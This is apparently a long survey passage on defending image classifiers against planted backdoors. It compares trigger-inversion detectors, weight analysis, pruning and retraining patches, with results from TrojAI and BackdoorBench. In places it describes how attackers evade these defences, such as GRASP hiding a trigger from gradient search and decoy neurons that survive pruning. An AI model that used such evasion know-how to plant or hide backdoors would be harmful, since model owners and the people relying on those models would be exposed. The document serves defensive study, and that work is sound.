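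The filter needs only the one classification that the owner would run anyway, compared with STRIP's hundred. But in the earlier example of rare triggers, a 5% false alarm rate produced close to 600 false alarms for each triggered input caught. Wang and colleagues intend the filter mainly to protect a model until its owner can patch it, and that many false alarms may be tolerable over a short period.

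### Triggers that the search does not fit

The outlier test compares the trigger's size with the sizes of the patterns needed to move images into clean classes, so it can miss a large trigger. On 32 × 32 pixel traffic sign images, the test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14, about a fifth of the image. On the face network with 1,283 classes, it still worked when the trigger covered 39% of the image. A pattern that makes a network classify more than a thousand different people as the same person has to be large even for a clean class, so a large trigger can still be small by comparison.

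An attacker can also weaken the outlier test by planting backdoors in many classes. The test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, although the search still recovered each trigger. If six of the ten masks in the example above had a size of 20, the median would be 20 and the clean classes would be the outliers. If an attacker instead gives one class several triggers, a single run of the search usually recovers only one of them, and a filter built from that trigger may miss the rest.

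The stop-sign backdoor violates the assumption that one pattern changes how every image is classified. The owner can search separately for each pair of source and target classes, but 43 classes make 1,806 pairs. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit classifier, which has only 90 pairs.

A mask and a fixed pattern cannot describe some triggers, such as a warp, whose effect on each pixel depends on the picture, or a trigger generated separately for each image. The search may still find a pattern that changes every label, but it isn't guaranteed to be small. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately Neural Cleanse classified CIFAR-10 networks as clean or backdoored. The accuracy was 76.4% for stickers, 63.7% for the warp and 58.1% for image-specific triggers.

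Attackers can also interfere with the search for the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that reshapes how the network's output changes near triggered images, so that a gradient-based search misses the trigger but the backdoor still works as well as before.

### Looking for the trigger inside the network

A warp changes different pixels in different pictures but may have much the same effect deeper in the network. FeatureRE, one of the methods that came out of TrojAI, uses this to constrain the search. Its developers observed that the activations of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, so some weighted sum of the activations is the same whatever the picture shows. The search therefore looks for a change to the image that produces both this constant sum and the attacker's label. According to Reese and colleagues, FeatureRE detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests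 that included the warp.

UNICORN, from some of the same researchers, also searches for a transformation of the image, for example into its frequencies, in which the trigger looks like a mask and a pattern. The triggers it found worked on 95.6% of images, but a pattern can work without being the one the attacker planted, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. When Mirzaei and colleagues tested UNICORN on warped triggers, it classified 65.3% of CIFAR-10 networks correctly, hardly better than Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF, which separates the features that ordinary classification needs from those the trigger uses, reached 86.8%.

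Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, looked for the neurons that respond to a trigger instead of trying to recover its pattern. They measure how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to a class that the network did not choose, such as "speed limit" when the input is a clean stop sign. One simple measure multiplies a neuron's activation by its weight for that class. A neuron with an activation of 0.2 and a weight of 5 contributes 1.0, while a neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.2. The first neuron is more suspicious, even though it is barely active, because a trigger that excited it strongly would push the answer towards "speed limit".

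For each class, the method ranks the neurons by this contribution, averaged over clean images. Starting from the top, it then sets them to twice the highest activation in the layer and measures how quickly accuracy on clean images falls. In a backdoored network, changing a few neurons is enough to make accuracy collapse. Sikka and colleagues argue that this happens because making a trigger robust to small changes concentrates its effect in a few neurons. A second network, trained on hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored, classifies the resulting curves.

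TrojAI released its models in numbered rounds. On the first three, the AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72, compared with 0.50, 0.63 and 0.61 for Neural Cleanse. The 0.50 is surprising because the round 1 triggers were small patches that worked on every class, which is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse is designed to detect. But the networks had only five classes, so there were only five mask sizes to compare, too few for a reliable outlier test. Sikka and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

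Their own method had trouble with the triggers that also defeat Neural Cleanse. In round 2, its AUROC was 0.83 for patches and 0.65 for photo filters. It was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class but only 0.55 when it worked on one, so this approach would probably miss the stop-sign backdoor.

Sikka and colleagues also found that the neurons that respond to the trigger respond to ordinary images of the attacker's class too. Wang and colleagues' filter relies on similar neurons, so it may reject genuine images of that class. With 43 equally common classes, a filter could reject every genuine speed limit sign and still have a false alarm rate of only 2.3%.

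### Searching with an image generator

Pixel searches have a further weakness. Clean networks have adversarial patterns too, and a search that is free to change any pixel can settle on one of those instead of the trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore restrict the search to patterns that an image generator can produce. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in small steps. Their method, DISTIL, lets the suspect classifier steer each step. If the generator would normally move the image $x_k$ towards an average $\mu_k$, DISTIL moves it towards

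$$\tilde\mu_k = \mu_k + \Sigma_k\,\nabla_{x_k}\log\frac{f_{\text{target}}(x_k)}{f_{\text{source}}(x_k)} + \lambda_1\eta_k.$$

The gradient points towards images that the classifier scores higher for the target class and lower for the source class, and $\Sigma_k$ scales it to the generator's uncertainty. The last term adds random noise $\eta_k$, scaled by $\lambda_1$. Adversarial patterns tend to be fragile, so the noise makes it harder for the search to settle on one. After 50 steps, DISTIL keeps the result if the classifier assigns it to the target class with high confidence, typically at least 95%. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

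This search needs no images from the owner, but judging the model requires some clean ones. DISTIL adds each recovered trigger to clean images of the source class and subtracts the probability of the source class from that of the target class. For example, a stop sign with the trigger added scores 0.85 if the model gives it 0.90 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "stop". DISTIL averages these scores over the images for each pair of classes and takes the highest average as the model's score.

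On BackdoorBench, DISTIL classified 88.5% of models correctly on average. It was much better than earlier methods on image-specific triggers, with 93.2% on CIFAR-10 compared with 79.2% for BTI-DBF, but slightly worse on the warp, with 84.4%. The TrojAI results are more mixed. The strongest competitor there was K-Arm, which speeds up a pixel search by working mostly on the classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast. Mirzaei and colleagues report these accuracies:

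| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 11 | 52.9% | 61.7% | 80.4% |

K-Arm does best in three of the six rounds, including the two easiest, but DISTIL's accuracy hardly falls as the rounds get harder. The generator accounts for most of this advantage. When Mirzaei and colleagues searched raw pixels instead, accuracy in round 11 dropped from 80.4% to 57.4%. Leaving out the noise lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points.

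DISTIL also has to search every pair of classes. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one the network represents most differently from it. In Mirzaei and colleagues' results, the faster version's accuracy is between two and six percentage points lower in every round, although they say that it does not sacrifice accuracy.

A run-time filter requires a trigger recovered for the attacker's target class, not just evidence that the model has a backdoor. On traffic-sign networks, DISTIL identified that class in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the attack, and Neural Cleanse did so in 20% to 65%. A filter built from the trigger for the most suspicious class would therefore often screen for the wrong pattern.

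### Trigger inversion against weight analysis in TrojAI

The main alternative in TrojAI was weight analysis, which doesn't run the model on any image. It trains a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored, using either statistics of their weights or selected weights as inputs. One version subtracts the weights of a reference model, keeps the 1,000 most informative differences and fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

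In the first four rounds, all on image classification, the best trigger-inversion entries had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93. For the three later image rounds, Reese and colleagues give results for both approaches:

| Round | Best trigger inversion | Best weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection (August 2022) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, classification (September 2022) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection (February 2023) | 0.93 | 0.75 |

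The version with the reference model scored 0.99 in round 11 but no better than 0.56 in round 13. The most likely reason is a difference in how closely the training examples matched the models under test. Round 10 had two network designs and one dataset, which favoured trained classifiers, according to the developers of a competing inversion method. Round 13 mixed several datasets and offered only 121 example models. Weight analysis also works better when all the models descend from the same pre-trained network, because their neurons are then in the same order. In a separate competition, the method scored 0.44 on traffic-sign transformers trained from scratch. Sorting the weights by size to remove the effect of neuron order raised the score to 0.90.

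Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. That is fair for the programme as a whole, but an owner with a few hundred similar models for comparison might do better with weight analysis, as in round 11. Weight analysis is also much faster once trained. Round 10 allowed only ten minutes per model, while older trigger searches needed about 50 hours because they had to consider every possible object and position.

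However, weight analysis produces only a probability that the model has a backdoor, so the owner gets no trigger to filter for and no proof to show a supplier. One of the TrojAI teams suggests screening models with weight analysis and then running a trigger search on the suspicious ones.

### Natural Trojans

A search for small, powerful patterns can also find natural Trojans in models that nobody attacked. The TrojAI analysts who studied them preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "Trojan" implies that somebody intended the fault.

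The analysts began by taking each team's best detector and listing the clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly called backdoored. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of all clean models. Compared with randomly drawn groups of clean models, the misjudged ones had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial inputs. The pattern did not hold in every round, and many other models with the same training caused no false alarms.

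They then looked for natural triggers directly in the traffic-sign networks of round 11. For each network, they optimised a patch covering 5% to 15% of the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, to push images of one class towards a single wrong label. On backdoored networks, this sometimes rediscovered the attack. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the attacker's label.

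After the analysts removed the patches that overlapped with a planted attack, clean and backdoored networks looked much the same. No remaining patch of this size worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always work. Patches of random noise or an unfamiliar sign rarely worked at this size, so a natural trigger needs particular content and does not work just by blocking part of the image.

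The analysts concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted the programme's scores. But round 11 was a poor test of this, because only one of its 108 clean models had misled half of the teams, compared with 7 of 50 in round 1.

A natural weakness need not involve a patch. The analysts also trained a network to recognise about 60 kinds of site in satellite images and asked whether its error rate for one kind depended on something irrelevant, such as cloud or the time of day. For two groups of $n$ and $n'$ images with error rates $p$ and $p'$, and an error rate of $p^*$ over both groups together, they computed

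$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

If the network misclassified 30 of 100 morning images and 20 of 100 others, $S$ would be about 1.6, which could easily be chance. For military facilities, comparing images taken from 8 to 9 in the morning with all others gave an $S$ of −14.3. The analysts picked the most extreme of 288 possible time windows, which exaggerates the score, but chance would not produce a value that large. The hour itself may not matter, though, because the method assumes that time of day is unrelated to everything else about the image, and morning images may come from different places.

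Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, discards natural triggers. It finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of two classes also swaps the labels. It then does the same for images of one class with and without the suspicious trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural, because it merely imitates a real difference between the classes. Reese and colleagues report that adding this step to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%.

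Wang and colleagues take the opposite view of the innocent classes that their test flagged. They treat these false alarms as useful warnings and patch those classes too, because they really are easier to reach than the others. Ex-Ray's rule suits a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, but an accidental weakness that makes a car misread a stop sign is just as dangerous as a planted one.

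Removing every such pattern is not a sensible goal either. In the round 11 tests, a large patch in the background changed the answers of both clean and backdoored networks, probably because they treated it as the main sign, and a sign classifier has to respond to signs. Reese and colleagues describe a network that identifies buildings from the air and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could disguise a base as a school by building a pitch on it. Training the network to ignore pitches would prevent that, but would also remove evidence that correctly identifies many real schools.

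## How a model is patched, and how patching compares with detection

An owner who has recovered a trigger can use it to filter inputs or to patch the model. To patch the model, the owner adds the trigger to clean images and retrains the network to label them correctly, so that the trigger stops working. Other patching methods don't require a recovered trigger. They remove or retrain the neurons or weights that a backdoor probably uses. An owner who has never seen the trigger can measure how any patch affects clean accuracy, but not how it affects the backdoor.

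### Unlearning a recovered trigger

After their trigger search, Wang and colleagues apply a patch called unlearning:

1. Take a clean sample about a tenth the size of the original training data.
2. Add the recovered trigger to 20% of these images and keep their correct labels.
3. Retrain the network on the whole sample once.

As a control, they also retrained each network on clean images without adding the trigger. The attack success rates (ASR) below are for the attacker's real trigger:

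| Network | ASR before | ASR after unlearning | ASR after clean retraining | Clean accuracy, before → after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| Faces, second dataset | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Faces, specially designed square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
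| Faces, specially designed watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

Retraining on clean images left the backdoor almost intact in the first four networks. In the last two, the attacker had retuned particular neurons, and clean images alone were enough to reset them. The attack had also lowered those two networks' clean accuracy from 77.2%, which helps explain why that accuracy rose after the patch.

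Because training determines which weights change, unlearning doesn't assume that the backdoor sits in any particular part of the network, but it does assume that the recovered trigger works much like the real one. Wang and colleagues' other patch, which removes the neurons that the recovered trigger excites most, depends even more on this similarity. Removing 30% of the neurons in one layer of the network with the specially designed square reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An owner would have only the recovered trigger to test, so they would miss the remaining backdoor.

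### Pruning idle neurons, then retraining

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the observation that triggered images activate neurons that stay idle on clean images. Their patch needs a set of clean images but no trigger:

1. Run the clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, where a "neuron" is a whole filter.
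2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images has dropped by a set amount, about 4% in their pruning tests.
3. Fine-tune what remains, which means retraining it gently on clean images.

Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a trojan because a neuron that outputs zero for every clean image has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and training leaves its weights unchanged. On a network that classifies traffic signs, fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate only from 99% to 92%.

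Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker can train a clean network, remove its idle neurons, train the backdoor into the remaining neurons and then put the idle ones back as decoys. The owner's pruning removes the decoys first. On a face-recognition network attacked this way, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images can still change the weights of the backdoored neurons, because ordinary recognition also uses those neurons and clean images therefore produce gradients there.

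Combining the two steps removed the face backdoor completely in both versions of the attack, without lowering clean accuracy. On traffic signs, the success rate fell from 99% to 29% for the ordinary attack and from 90% to 37% for the one designed to survive pruning. The remaining 29% and 37% are less bad than they look, because any wrong label counted as a success in the traffic-sign attack.

Liu and colleagues treat the choice of patch as a game in which the owner's score is clean accuracy minus the ASR. On traffic signs, Fine-Pruning scores 0.585 against the ordinary attack and 0.508 against the other attack, while fine-tuning scores −0.064 and 0.453. Fine-Pruning is therefore the owner's better choice against either attack. However, the game gives the attacker only these two options. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to a nearby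 solution that still contains the backdoor.

### Pruning neurons that small changes can activate

A backdoor neuron may be inactive on clean images but easy to activate. Suppose its weighted input on a clean image is 2.0 and its bias is −2.1. The sum is −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the sum becomes 2.8 − 1.26 = 1.54, and the neuron fires without a trigger.

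Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for the changes of this kind that most reduced accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under changes of the same size, and in most of those errors they predicted the attacker's label.

Their patch, ANP, gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and looks for the masks $m$ that minimise

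$$\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $n$ is the number of neurons. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second penalises masks that leave the network vulnerable to the worst changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ within a limit $\epsilon$, set at 0.4 in the main experiments. The algorithm alternates between finding harmful changes and adjusting the masks, then removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2, with no other retraining.

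The network in the main experiments has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few enough values to learn that it can work with 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Against six attacks, it cut the average ASR from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Fine-Pruning did worse with the same images, leaving an ASR of 65% for a blended trigger.

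ANP assumes that a limited number of neurons carry the backdoor and that these neurons are unusually sensitive. Its results also depend on its settings. On the network with the blended trigger, a one-step search for harmful changes left an ASR of 0.5% and a clean accuracy of 93.4%. A ten-step search left an ASR of 31.3% and a clean accuracy of 94.3%, because the longer search made too many harmless neurons look like part of the backdoor. An owner who chose between the two by clean accuracy would pick the worse patch. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a backdoor that the owner plants, which helps if the attacker's backdoor behaves similarly.

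### Finding a harmful pattern and training it away

Unlearning finds a trigger once and then retrains the network. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, instead alternate between the two, with a method called i-BAU. It seeks weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big),$$

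where the $x_i$ are $n$ clean images and $y_i$ their correct labels. The inner step finds one pattern $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that does the most damage when added to all the images. The outer step changes the weights so that the network classifies those altered images correctly. The search then starts again on the updated network.

Simply alternating between finding the most harmful pattern and updating the weights gave erratic results over 20 runs. This method doesn't account for how each weight update changes which pattern is most harmful. i-BAU estimates how the pattern would shift as the weights change and includes that effect in the update.

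The method does not assume which neurons hold the backdoor, or which classes the attacker targets or how many. It does assume that the trigger resembles a limited change that the defender can add to every image. This assumption fits a faint blend better than a warp, although Zeng and colleagues report that i-BAU also worked against warps in separate tests.

With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, i-BAU reduced the ASR of seven single-target triggers to between 3% and 18% and lowered clean accuracy by one to three points. Random guessing would give the attacker's label 10% of the time. On traffic signs, i-BAU reduced every trigger's ASR to 5.2% or less. With only 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, it cut one trigger's ASR to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. With the same 100 images, Neural Cleanse left an ASR of 99.9%.

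Zeng and colleagues also found that Fine-Pruning left a white-square trigger working on 96.7% of CIFAR-10 images, while Wu and Wang measured 5.3% for a similar attack. The two teams used different networks and different shares of poisoned images. Whether a patch that relies on idle neurons works can evidently depend on the network.

### An evaluation with 122,236 experiments

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 16 patches work across 288 attack scenarios, which combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three shares of poisoned training images. The study gave each patch 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten random selections of those images. This produced 122,236 experiments. The total is slightly lower than the full grid would give, partly because the study ran Neural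 Cleanse, which takes longer with more classes, only on CIFAR-10.

Each experiment measured the attack success rate (ASR), the relative loss of clean accuracy, and the shortfall between accuracy on triggered images and the original clean accuracy, as a fraction of the latter. If a network's clean accuracy drops from 95% to 93%, and it then labels 60% of triggered images correctly, the relative loss is 2/95, or 2.1%, and the shortfall is 35/95, or 37%.

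Two methods from 2018, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning on clean images, served as baselines for the newer patches. None of the other pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's median results, though ANP and three others came close. Two methods meant to improve on ANP did consistently worse than it.

Among the methods that retrain the network, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning, and both lost more clean accuracy. FT-SAM trains the network to stay accurate even when its weights shift slightly in the worst direction, which helps it move away from the backdoored solution. For each image, SAU looks for a harmful pattern that makes the original and the partly patched network give the same wrong answer, then trains the network not to give that answer. Plain fine-tuning outperformed i-BAU on all three measures.

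Fine-tuning's success here seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that clean retraining left most backdoors working. The size of the training steps probably accounts for much of the difference. When Wu and Wang doubled the step size, ASR fell by an average of 95 points instead of 85, but clean accuracy fell by 7.0 points instead of 3.5.

Results also varied widely around the medians. Fine-Pruning and the other methods that rank neurons by a fixed measure usually had a low ASR, but it was high in a long tail of cases. The number of clean images, the type of attack and the dataset affected results most. Fine-tuning methods lost much more clean accuracy when they had few images, while pruning methods were steadier. Blended triggers and triggers hidden separately in each image were the hardest to remove. Results for most patching methods varied greatly even on the plain sticker, which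 Dunnett and colleagues found surprising because it is the oldest attack in the set.

Dunnett and colleagues used default or published settings, so careful tuning might have improved some results. But they point out that an owner can't tune a patch for low ASR without triggered images to measure it. The spread in results is dangerous because, without those images, an owner also can't tell whether a particular network is a typical case or in the tail.

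### One scale for patches and detectors

The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) makes it possible to compare a patch with a detector. It combines the fall in ASR, $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$, with the fall in clean accuracy, $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

If the ASR falls from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 90%, the DER is $(0.95 - 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.965$. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A perfect defence scores 1 only if the attack originally worked on every triggered image. If it worked on 30% of them, the highest possible score is 0.65.

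For a detector, Keenan and colleagues count every rejected image as one that the system did not label. Rejecting a triggered image lowers the ASR, and rejecting a clean image that the classifier would have labelled correctly lowers clean accuracy. They used this rule to compare functional attribution, their method of checking an image against trusted examples, with published results on BackdoorBench. In these tests, 5% of the training images carried the trigger. The scores for functional attribution below are for the class-wise version that uses concordance:

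| Dataset | ANP | Neural Cleanse | i-BAU | STRIP | TeCo | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (7 attacks) | 0.931 | 0.568 | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 (6) | 0.758 | 0.878 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.919 |
| Traffic signs (6) | 0.896 | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.939 |
| Tiny ImageNet (6) | 0.593 | 0.832 | 0.514 | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.914 |
| All 25 pairs | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.928 |

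The first three methods in the table are patches and the last three are detectors. On CIFAR-10, ANP easily beats STRIP and nearly matches functional attribution. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ANP and i-BAU do little better than no defence, while STRIP does better than it did on CIFAR-10. As a result, STRIP, the oldest of the detectors, ranks ahead of all three patches overall.

Other work supports the finding that patches get worse on harder datasets. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets. *SoK* (2025), a review of how backdoor defences are evaluated, concluded that performance on toy benchmarks does not carry over to realistic ones. ANP's tests on CIFAR-10 therefore give little idea of how well it would work on a network that distinguishes hundreds of kinds of object.

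### What the comparison hides

The detectors had an advantage in this comparison because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each one its highest DER. Finding that threshold requires triggered images, which the owner does not have.

The earlier example, with 1,000 clean and 200 triggered signs, shows how much this can matter. The classifier had a clean accuracy of 95% and an ASR of 90%. Suppose the detector's flags are unrelated to whether the classifier's answer is correct. At the middle threshold, the detector catches 85% of triggered images and rejects 5% of clean ones, so the DER is

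$$\frac{0.90\times 0.85 - 0.95\times 0.05 + 1}{2} \approx 0.86.$$

The loose threshold gives a DER of 0.83 and the strict one 0.72. A tester who wanted the highest DER would choose the middle threshold. An owner who had only clean images and wanted no more than 1% false alarms would choose the strict one, and get a DER 0.14 lower than the tester's. In the BackdoorBench results, functional attribution's overall lead over ANP is 0.13, so a realistic threshold could remove much of it. Keenan and colleagues suggest that owners could choose a false alarm rate on the trusted set and set the threshold to match, but the detector scores in this table are not based on thresholds set that way.

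The DER also counts rejecting a triggered image as a full success, although the system then gives no answer. A patched network might label the image correctly, but it would score no higher.

Dunnett and colleagues found that correct labels for triggered images are hard to restore, even with patches that lower the attack success rate (ASR). Patching therefore has less of an advantage over detection in this respect than it seems. Some designers do measure whether correct labels are restored; for example, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports accuracy on triggered images as well as ASR.

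The DER also treats a point of clean accuracy and a point of ASR as equally important. Using 100 clean images, i-BAU raised its network's error rate on ordinary images from 15% to 23%, yet the result corresponds to a DER of 0.94. If triggers are rare, those extra mistakes could easily do more harm than the backdoor.

*TARE* (2026) identifies a smaller bias in BackdoorBench's accuracy figures. The paper compares backdoored networks with twins trained the same way on unpoisoned images. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, the twins reached a clean accuracy of about 93.8%, but for the warp and one other attack they reached only 91.5%. In those two cases, the training never reduced its step size. A patch that includes more training might recover some of the lost accuracy and so appear to reduce accuracy less than it does. *TARE* finds that the bias affects the DER, but a 2.3-point difference in clean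 accuracy changes the DER by only about 0.01. That could change the ranking of two patches with similar scores but would not explain ANP's score on Tiny ImageNet.

### Newer patches

Some recent papers report much better patching results on the harder dataset. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates how a trigger would change the network's activations rather than how it would change the image. It reports a DER of 0.981 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.984 against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. Both scores are higher than functional attribution's averages, and the patch needs no run-time check.

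However, these scores come from the patch's designers, who ran different experiments from those in the table above. Such scores often drop in later tests. For example, Wu and Wang's average results for ANP on CIFAR-10 correspond to a DER of 0.975, but the DER was 0.931 in the BackdoorBench comparison.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett et al., 2025) uses a mask to suppress the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. The mask's inverse helps generate candidate triggers, which the method then uses to improve the mask. Dunnett and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier pruning methods, works with few clean images and rivals the best retraining methods. It is particularly good at restoring correct labels on triggered images, which was the main weakness of the patches in the 2024 evaluation.

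Attacks have improved too. *UNIT* introduces a patch that narrows the range of each neuron's activations, and tests it and other patches against two recent attacks that leave the poisoned training images correctly labeled. All the patches, including *UNIT*'s, worked against the plain sticker but did less well against the new attacks. *UNIT*'s patch did better against them than the others did.

### Should the owner look for a backdoor first?

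The owner could avoid most of the cost of patching clean models by testing each model first and patching only the suspicious ones.

Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor and that patching a model lowers its clean accuracy by 1.5 points, about the average for ANP in Wu and Wang's experiments. If the owner first uses a test that detects 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, the owner can patch only the flagged models, about 11% of the total. The average loss across all models then falls from 1.5 points to 0.16, but one backdoored model in five goes into use unpatched.

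Neural Cleanse patches a class only after its search has flagged that class, so *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) lists its results on clean models as not applicable. The disadvantage is that a backdoor the search misses is left unpatched. This is presumably why Neural Cleanse scored exactly 0.500, the score for doing nothing, against five of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 in BackdoorBench. Against ISSBA, where the patch did take effect, it scored 0.959.

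The case for patching everything is that it's simpler and gives the attacker no test to evade. It can also be quick and have little effect on accuracy. Fine-Pruning took minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days, and in the 2018 experiments Fine-Pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. When Wang and colleagues patched classes that their search had wrongly flagged, accuracy fell by less than one point. Some patches may also help clean models. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* tests its methods on networks that have overfitted to unbalanced training data, as well as on backdoored ones.

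The better policy depends largely on how many clean images the owner has. With thousands, the owner can patch every model, measure the loss of accuracy on images not used for the patch, and discard any patch that lowers accuracy too much. With two images per class, a retraining patch can seriously reduce accuracy, and holding back images to measure the loss leaves even fewer for the patch, so testing the model first becomes more attractive. Pruning is also an option, since it performed better than retraining with few images in Dunnett and colleagues' experiments.

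## Repairing a model from coarse signals of inconsistency

All the patches described so far are applied before anyone uses the model. Once it is in use, there may be new evidence that an output is probably wrong, such as a driver's complaint that the car failed to stop at a stop sign, or conflicting readings from two sensors about what is ahead. This kind of evidence is a coarse signal of inconsistency. It doesn't identify the trigger or the backdoor's location in the model.

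What a patch can aim at depends on how much the owner knows. From least to most, the possibilities are roughly these:

| What the owner has | What a patch can aim at | What the owner still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Idle or fragile neurons, or any pattern that does damage | Whether there is a backdoor at all |
| Two models or two views that disagree | The disputed images | Which answer is wrong, and why |
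| One reported error | The answer on that image | What caused it, and which other images it affects |
| The region responsible | Everything that looks like that region | Whether the region is the whole trigger |
| The trigger | The trigger on any clean image | Whether there are other triggers |
| Labelled triggered images | The backdoor itself, with a direct measure of success | Whether there are other triggers |

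The order isn't strict, since disagreements over thousands of images may be more useful than one complaint. Most of the pruning and retraining methods start from clean, labelled images. *REFINE* (2025) needs only unlabelled ones, though it trains a module that transforms the input instead of patching the weights. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, it still lowered the ASR of a sticker, but it also lowered clean accuracy.

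### Most flagged images are harmless

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, 1% of which are triggered, and a run-time check flags 90% of the triggered images and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 90 of the 100 triggered images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged images, or about 15%, are triggered.

The owner could train the network to stop giving its current answers on the flagged images. But if the network classifies 95% of clean images correctly, and the false alarms are unrelated to its mistakes, about 470 of those answers were right. The training would then penalize five correct answers for every triggered answer.

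Pruning is less affected by false alarms, as long as they are random. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1.5 over the flagged images and 0.01 over the rest, so comparing the two groups still identifies it. But false alarms often have something in common. If 300 of them show snow and few unflagged images do, a neuron with an activation of 10 for snow and 0 otherwise averages 5.1 over the flagged images, and the patch would remove it before the trigger neuron.

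A flag doesn't supply the correct label either. If a check rejects the answer "speed limit", 42 other kinds of traffic sign remain possible, and the original answer was right for about 80% of the flagged images.

The owner can narrow the set by looking at the labels, because every successful trigger in an all-to-one attack produces the same label. If the false alarms are spread evenly over 43 classes, only about 12 of them have the label "speed limit", so nearly 90% of the flagged "speed limit" images are triggered. But some detectors flag clean images far more often in the attacker's class, as IBD-PSC did with the warp. At its rate of 69%, the flagged "speed limit" images would include about 160 clean images as well as the 90 triggered ones, so only 36% would be triggered.

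A simpler remedy is to pay somebody to label all 585 images. This takes a few hours at most and produces 90 triggered images with correct labels, which is the best evidence in the table. It works even when the trigger is a warp that nobody notices, because the labeler only has to identify the sign.

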